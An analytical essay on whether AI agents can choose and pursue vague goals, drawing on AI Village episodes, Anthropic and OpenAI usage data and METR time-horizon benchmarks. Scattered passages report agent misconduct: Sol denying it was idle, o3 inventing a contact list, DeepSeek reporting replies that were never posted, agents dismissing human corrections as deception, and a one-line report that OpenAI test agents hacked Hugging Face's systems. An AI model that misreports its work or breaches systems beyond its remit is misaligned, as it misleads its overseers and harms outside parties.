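Claude Opus 5 had the most impressive results. It disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures by finding counterexamples, and it regularly withdrew its own mistakes. But a person chose this work for it, reassigning it from word puzzles to mathematics in late July, and it had seven disproofs by that evening. The conjectures also vary in difficulty. Opus 5 refuted its first refereed conjecture by a human author only in August, after more than 30 other disproofs. A program can check a proposed counterexample,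 so Opus 5 had ended up with work much like level (b), where a score shows which attempts succeed.

GPT-5.6 Sol had to maximize its holdings of mana, the play money on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. It wrote itself strict rules for limiting losses and documenting every bet, then spent weeks following them while placing almost no bets. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when an organizer asked about this, Sol first denied being idle, then admitted that its process had become too elaborate to earn much. It changed its approach only after another agent passed on a human collaborator's criticism. It placed about 16 bets that day and finished with a trading profit of roughly 1,515 mana.

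Limiting losses was a sensible subgoal, but Sol pursued it so thoroughly that it blocked the goal it was meant to serve. Other agents in the Village must have had similar problems, because many corrected themselves when an organizer asked every agent on August 12 to check whether its work served its goal. Like GPT-5 with its unchecked PDF files, they could check their work but often didn't until someone suggested it.

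A suggestion wasn't always enough. In November an organizer told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its Twitter posts had become repetitive and offered it a week off from posting. It agreed and spent the rest of the day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis called "Architecture of Friction".

Since November 11, the agents have been working together on a census of the world's AI agents, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as leaders. Sol's notes for this goal contain an instruction to wait for work addressed to it by name rather than infer a task from general discussion.

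### What the group does to a plan

In the spring of 2025, the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. While they were planning the event, o3 claimed there was a contact list with 93 names. No such list existed, but the other agents agreed with o3 and began to rely on the list. Tekofsky reports that every agent lost more than eight hours to this, which was over four days' work at the time. About 23 people eventually came to the event in a San Francisco park.

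Agreement can also make a plan too large. In August 2025 the agents discussed what they might do if they could ask people to do tasks in the physical world. Claude Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Then each agent praised the last suggestion and added another that made some sense given the one before. Kozobarich writes that within five minutes they had a plan for time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public buildings and a story told across continents, all coordinated over 24 time zones. When they tried to collect the first data, they were unable to share a working link to a form for two days.

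Once several agents believe something, correcting them may not work. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them. They treated the record of their search in their logs as evidence that the document existed.

Sharing information helped in the games week. Agents announced which games they were doing well in, and others switched to those games and got higher totals than they would have alone. When the organizers repeated the goal without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had found. This is about as close as the Village comes to a controlled comparison. It suggests that agents hardly looked for alternatives on their own, and that the chat gave them some. The scores were low in any case. In *Claude Plays... Whatever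 it Wants*, Binksmith counts no games won, although Tekofsky credits Claude Opus 4 with one skillful win.

The chat therefore spreads whatever the agents post in it, and they did badly when they copied a claim that none of them had checked. Game scores were easier to check. By the autumn of 2026, the agents had also become much better at finding each other's mistakes. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reported seven replies from software developers, Claude Opus 4.8 found that the comments had never been posted, and DeepSeek lowered its self-rating from 98.2 to about 30. In another case, four agents ran a program by Opus 5 without finding a problem, but two others found two faults by reading its code.

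Most of these corrections concerned facts and details. DeepSeek changed its project after its false figures were exposed, so agents can prompt one another to change direction. But a person prompted the change for the Gemini models in December, for the leader project in May, and later for Opus 5 and Sol. A handful of cases from AI-written summaries can't show how often this happens, and the organizers step in precisely when agents have gone far off course.

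The organizers also ran a few experiments with a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals, and it was typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky gives no figures, but the result isn't surprising for a group without a fixed division of labor, since Cursor's flat group also gained little from having more agents.

The Village's agents cooperated well when the work came in separate pieces. In February 2026, about a dozen of them expanded a record of the Village's history from 276 events to 487 in one day. Each agent reserved a block of entry numbers in the chat before adding its events, so they rarely overwrote each other's work. This worked well, but it didn't require them to agree on what was worth doing.

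### One copy of each model

The organizers describe events in the Village as existence proofs, meaning that an event shows that agents can behave in some way but not how often they do. The Village mostly has only one copy of each model, and each copy has its own long history. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its notes with reports of faulty software while trying to open an online shop. Afterwards it took each wrong click for another fault, whereas a fresh copy might have clicked again and moved on.

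Poor computer use also makes the agents' plans hard to judge, especially in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept missing the buttons. Its plan for the shop may have been reasonable, but nobody could tell whether it worked. Agents that run commands instead of clicking would probably do better.

The scaffold is a less likely explanation for the failures. The organizers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code for four months and noticed no major difference between the two copies. The comparison was informal and covered one model, but it ran much longer than most tests of scaffolds.

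The successes also call for some caution. Viewers of the Village were often the agents' audience and customers, so an agent that gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week had an advantage over an unknown writer. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in the Village as setup only, but this understates it, because many changes of direction followed a message from a person.

AI Digest has published more than a year of the agents' transcripts. Researchers could use them to count how often an agent abandoned a failing project before anyone told it to.

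## Usage records and the laboratories' own measurements

Companies that sell agents have records of far more work than the Village has produced. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In these sessions a person was at the keyboard and could redirect Claude at any point, whereas the Village's organizers might send the agents one message in a day.

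### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic used a classifier, a language model that reads a session's transcript and labels its contents. It listed all the meaningful decisions in the session and divided them into planning and execution. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution covers which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The classifier then credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

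Suppose a user asks Claude to speed up a web page and to stop once it loads in one second. The user has made two planning decisions, the aim and the stopping point. If Claude decides to shrink the images rather than rewrite the page, that is a third planning decision. Choosing the command to shrink them is part of execution.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

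That summary slightly understates what Claude does. An agent that writes a script to reproduce a bug before fixing it has set itself a subgoal, but the classifier could well label this as a choice of code and commands. The 80% of execution decisions that Claude makes therefore probably include many small subgoals.

The 70% also partly reflects how people use the product. A typical session has about four turns, each consisting of a prompt from the user and around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a test. Because the user writes the first prompt, they nearly always make the most important planning decision before Claude acts, so even a perfect AI planner would make well under 100% of the planning decisions.

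Some users gave up much more control than others. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### What expertise changes

Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user or Claude more often corrected the other. Job titles didn't matter, so an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert at a task if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case the script gets wrong.

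A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. People who can say what they want therefore get longer stretches of independent work from the agent. But Claude also worked longer when it did most of the planning itself. Because a long run can follow either a very precise request or a very loose one, its length alone doesn't indicate which kind of request led to it.

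Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user saying so. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, so the gap doesn't simply come from experts picking easier work.

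Some of the gap in outcomes may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. If a user misunderstands the problem and Claude has to keep correcting them, the session gets a lower expertise rating and is also more likely to fail.

A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Claude seems to make up for a user's lack of programming knowledge much better than for a poor grasp of the problem, which suggests that users still do much of the work of figuring out what they want. Anthropic proposes tracking whether expertise becomes less valuable over time, since a decline would suggest that models had begun to supply the judgment users bring now.

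### What people hand over

Users chose this division of labor. A manager might keep the planning because Claude does it badly, because only the manager knows what the customer said, or because the manager will be blamed if the project fails. People can also let Claude plan and not notice that it planned badly. Claude's 30% share of planning decisions is therefore not an upper limit on what it could do, nor evidence that those decisions were good.

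Anthropic could learn more by giving Claude only the broad aim of each task in a random sample and having the users grade the results. The difference between those grades and the grades for ordinary sessions would show how much the users' planning had contributed.

The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts Claude and nobody is there to steer it. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. These runs may well include the ones in which agents plan the most, but they could also include thousands of routine jobs with a fixed list of steps.

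IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) describes a later Anthropic study of how scientists use Claude, which covered 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Researchers spend 7.1% of their working time coming up with ideas and hypotheses, but this work made up only 4.2% of sessions in Claude's general products and 2.1% of those in Claude Code. Data analysis takes 27.6% of their time and made up 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions.

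Collecting data was also rare in the sessions compared with the time scientists spend on it, and the obvious explanation is that Claude can't do physical lab work. Having ideas requires no equipment, so scientists must have another reason for asking Claude for fewer of them. They may find its ideas poor, or they may like having their own. Asking for a hypothesis also takes much less typing than analyzing a data set, and a good idea can come up in the middle of an analysis. In a survey of 528 scientists who actively use AI, respondents likewise said they used it less for ideas than for analysis and writing.

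Records of delegated work also omit what agents do without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents organized work that nobody had assigned. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the agents also hacked the systems of the start-up Hugging Face that month.

### Handing Claude a vague problem

The laboratories' own staff might demand more of agents than most customers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company uses Claude to develop new models. It claims that an engineer can give Claude an underspecified problem and leave it to find the method. It also acknowledges "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgment in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

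Anthropic explains the difference by describing an employee's career. A new employee might have to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now do much of the experienced employee's work but is still well short of doing the most senior people's. On the five levels of specification, Claude performs fairly well at level (c) and much less well at level (d).

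In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take a person two to three days.

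Claude had to choose its own subgoals here, and it evidently chose them well. But a crash is an unusually clear sign of a problem, and Claude could test each guess by checking whether the jobs still crashed.

Anthropic also reports success rates for Claude Code sessions by difficulty. The hardest group contains problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

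This is probably the most direct figure any laboratory has published on vague work, but it has a serious weakness. An engineer who doesn't know what the answer looks like may not correct a wrong one, and the judge would then probably count the session as a success. The tasks also changed from month to month as engineers learned what to give Claude. The 76% could easily be too high, but a rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and Anthropic says its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less for a year.

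Progress has been faster still when someone else sets a measurable goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is a level (b) task. The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the original code was, so it doesn't show how much faster real training would be.

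### Choosing the next research step

To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher took a detour that held up the work. It showed various Claude models everything before that moment and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

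There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model is better than the researcher. Anthropic says that the comparison isn't like-for-like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

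A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose every moment in research is either a detour, where Claude has the better idea 64% of the time, or a strong move, where it has the better idea 20% of the time. Claude would then match the researcher overall only if about 68% of the moments were detours (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong that often. This is only a guide to the size of the effect, because real research also has many moments between these extremes and the 20% isn't a figure for Mythos Preview alone.

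Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. The result rules out a judge that always prefers Claude's suggestions, but it could still have a milder preference. A bigger problem is that the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's step. This probably helped the models when the researcher's step had failed and hurt them when it had succeeded, so the 64% may be too high and the 20% too low.

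The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same moments. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the 129 comparisons than Opus 4.5, which is fair evidence of improvement, though some of the difference could be chance.

This test doesn't measure whether a model can abandon a whole approach that isn't working, a skill that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. Anthropic selected the moments, so the model never had to notice that it was time to reconsider. It also hadn't already spent hours on its own approach to each problem.

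Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most and that people still do it. It replies that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this work. That reply is about how useful Claude can be without good judgment. Anthropic also replies that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. This is quite possible, but the rise from 51% to 64% is weak evidence for it.

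### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI wanted a similar but much more detailed one for AI research, so it listed over 60 tasks and rated how far current AI systems automate each one.

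| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
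| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference.)

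"Leads" is a misleading word for level 4 because it suggests that Claude sets the project's direction. At that level, a person makes the request, corrects the course of the work and approves the result, while Claude works out how to fulfill the request. Only at level 5, in Anthropic's version of the scale, would an AI system identify the problem and decide what work it required. The index is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim in June that people supply the goal and Claude can supply the method.

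The index also doesn't measure how vague the requests are. "Make this training code 20% faster" and "find out why the new model is worse at chemistry" are both high-level requests, and Claude could lead on either. If most of the 26% resembles the first request, Claude does a lot of work without help but rarely has to decide what counts as an answer.

The rise over six months may look more sudden than it was. If Claude's share of the work on many tasks grew steadily from 60% to 75%, and a rater moved a task from level 3 to level 4 at about 70%, all those tasks would change level within a short time. The rise could still reflect a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude became 26 times as independent.

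Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and says in its September post that its own models made the ratings. Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective". A Claude model may overstate Claude's role when it rates whether Claude led a task, and people at an AI company may overstate it when they write to colleagues. Outside experts could check this by rating a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its employees have, which would make such a check possible.

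### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's measurements show it has reached this goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

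The definition requires OpenAI's system only to do well-defined tasks, which are closer to levels (a) and (b) than to (d). A human intern might spend a summer on a loosely described question.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI sorted the text these agents produced using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which begins with a "decide" phase that covers what to work on and what to continue. Agents produced more text in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

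That fraction probably understates how much planning the agents do. An agent can write "this approach has failed, try the other one" in ten words and then produce 5,000 lines of code. Counting text makes the code look hundreds of times more important, although the decision may have mattered more. The headline figure in Anthropic's index does measure how independently Claude works, but it doesn't separate deciding from the other phases. If either company rated how independently its agents handle the "decide" tasks alone, the rating would come much closer to measuring whether they can choose a direction.

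OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in the six months before the report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says agents still need considerable steering, especially on more complex tasks.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's 76% on open-ended problems, which counts only sessions that needed no corrections, because the two companies measured different things. How long a problem takes doesn't depend only on how open-ended it is. Some of OpenAI's interventions may also have had little to do with the agent's plan, like most of those in the iPhone app project.

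OpenAI measured success only in sessions whose outcomes it could establish. It is much easier to check whether a program runs than whether an agent explored the right question, so the vaguest work is probably underrepresented. Even among the remaining tasks, which were probably easier to check, people had to step in during more than half of the longer successful sessions.

### Asking the staff

Laboratories also survey their employees about what the models can do. Anthropic relied on one of these surveys in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument was that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

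METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, scoring too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. This made the weakness of the survey a bigger problem.

One of the survey's questions was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold or tools. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the survey was a problem. One respondent never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. (People are well calibrated if the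 things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway. By the time of the review, METR had done its own evaluation of the model, and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

The answer to the question about entry-level researchers also depends on several abilities at once. A respondent might say no because the model writes bad code, because it forgets instructions, or because it can't tell which experiment is worth running. To learn about goal-setting, a survey would have to ask about it separately, for example how often employees had given Claude only a broad aim and then kept the plan it made.

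Surveys about productivity have similar problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview. The median answer was about four times as much as without any AI, but Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

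AI agents can increase the speed of work more than its value. For example, an employee can use an agent to run ten experiments in the time it used to take to run one, but nine of them may not have been worth running. In METR's own survey of AI use at work (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives some tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

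### An outside look at Anthropic's records

METR later got much better evidence than a survey when Anthropic invited it to study internal data and interview staff from mid-August to late October 2026. METR published its findings on November 5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research explains much of the speedup.

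Diario Popular reports that METR used Anthropic's own index of test results to estimate that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The tests in that index are easy to check, and METR warned that they might exaggerate how much the models have improved. The speedup could therefore be real but limited to work with clear criteria for success.

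Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR said it understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But the researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions might come soon.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their own work. That is a reasonable concern, but because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgment about what the signs of life were and whether any of them involved Claude choosing what to work on.

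## Whether long task horizons show skill with vague goals

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, applies to well-specified tasks, as does its estimate of Anthropic's speedup. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that models complete half the time. It has grown from minutes to about a working week in under four years, and many people take this as a sign that agents will soon run whole projects by themselves. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized readers in 2025 for already treating the trend as proof that AI would replace most remote workers within five years.

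### How METR computes a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. Each agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

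A simple form of the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Now suppose the same model does much worse on vague tasks, with a horizon of one hour. It completes half of the vague tasks that take a person one hour and about 8% of those that take 12 hours. If METR tested it on an equal mix of clear and vague tasks, its measured horizon would be about 3.5 hours. If only one task in ten were vague, the horizon would be ten hours, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that the model rarely completes long, vague tasks. A measured horizon therefore always depends on the mix of tasks in the test.

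Even within METR's suite, success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

### The current figures

The first four figures in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable.

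| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

By the spring of 2026, METR's old task suite had few tasks left that were hard enough for the strongest models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any time horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

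*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, describes a new suite with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that puts Astra's time horizon at a working week and the doubling time for horizons at roughly 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year.

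The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

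### What the tasks leave out

METR says that a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The people it times have little background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

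Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes further limitations from METR's original paper. Automatic scoring tends to "reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments", and few of the tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A model that can't finish a clear two-hour task is unlikely to be able to run a department.

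Long METR tasks test some parts of goal-setting more than others. An agent has to break the task into steps, notice when a step has failed and backtrack. But the instructions state the aim, so the agent has little to infer about it. Ranking subgoals matters less when time and money are plentiful, and clear success criteria make it easier to know when to stop.

### The argument from length

The trend toward longer task horizons could be read as growing autonomy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. If that was the main obstacle, longer horizons mean agents are getting better at overcoming it.

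METR also doesn't count a collection of small jobs as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, repeated, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The instructions don't list these faults, so to finish a 12-hour task of this kind, the agent has to set dozens of subgoals of its own and drop the ones that don't work.

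Simon's view of ill-structured problems supports this. If a vague project is mostly a series of clear pieces, an agent that can handle longer pieces needs fewer of them and less coordination. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, applies a similar idea to software. According to AI Productivity, she says a month-long project is usually dozens of smaller tasks that agents can do in parallel. She had also found her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative a month after making them, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

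Someone has to divide the month-long project into those tasks, though. Cursor's planners did this, but for a web browser, which is a familiar product. Cotra herself expects the concept of a time horizon to start breaking down beyond about 100 hours. AI Productivity describes a task of that length as more than a longer version of a five-hour one.

### The argument from direction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, argue that success on checkable tasks can't show that agents are ready for open-ended research, where it often isn't clear whether an attempt has succeeded and the researcher may need to try an unconventional approach. They accept that agents can quickly make AI systems cheaper and faster, since anyone can measure those improvements.

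Their argument applies to time horizons because a task's length and its vagueness are separate properties. An engineer may spend 40 hours making a program pass a given test without asking whether the program is worth having, while a manager may decide in ten minutes that nobody needs it. Lee makes the same point about ordinary workplaces, where it may be unclear what needs doing and the goal can change halfway through.

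Both arguments are partly right. A long task horizon is real evidence that an agent can plan toward a given goal, and it no longer makes sense to say that models that finish a week's work can't plan. But it is weak evidence that an agent can choose the goal, because METR chooses it in these tests.

### Models measured in both ways

If a long task horizon were enough to show skill with vague goals, models with long horizons should also do well on vague work of similar length. METR's November report is the best test of this so far because one organization measured both. It included tasks that require judgment and have no simple check, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff scored the models' designs and considered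 none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yet models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with a count of zero useful designs, unless a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. According to Faisal's summary, no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work.

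Earlier results show a similar pattern. Mythos Preview had a horizon of around 16 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, and did better in Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step. Astra, whose horizon was a working week, did best of the nine agents that wrote follow-up papers, although none of its papers met every requirement.

Horizons therefore seem to predict fairly well which of two models will do better on vaguer work, but they are a bad guide to how much of that work either model can do. Newer models are also better at nearly everything, so the correlation doesn't show that finishing longer tasks improves their judgment.

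A task with a clear goal can still be hard. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. Two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

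METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The aim and the score were clear, so the agents must have struggled to find and carry out good ideas in a field that people had already searched thoroughly.

### The horizon on real work

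In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records published by OpenAI and Google of how often agents succeed at their employees' tasks. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, so the gap is widening.

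The success rates of OpenAI's agents have risen quickly, however. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that between March and the company's November update, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

A rough calculation shows how both accounts can be true. It uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups and fits a curve like METR's through each pair of success rates. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in November, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude because each curve has only two points, and 16 minutes is far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents now succeed at many long tasks they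 used to fail, without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to METR's chart on similar grounds, because a 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who needs reliable work.

The 33-fold gap is also uncertain evidence about vague goals. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person new to the project would take, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about threefold. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, so that kind of vagueness can't explain the remaining gap.

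Success rates by type of work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run its models, even though that code isn't an especially vague assignment. OpenAI notes that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the models' progress.

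*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall in six models that tried real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, not even the top two on Epoch's own capabilities index. Agents find real work harder than benchmarks, but vague goals are only one of the reasons.

### What forecasters do with the gap

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable systems. Naam says the original scenario overestimates the length of real-world tasks agents can complete by a factor of more than 100, though he credits the project with recognizing that benchmark hours and real-world hours might differ. The project has since updated its forecasts.

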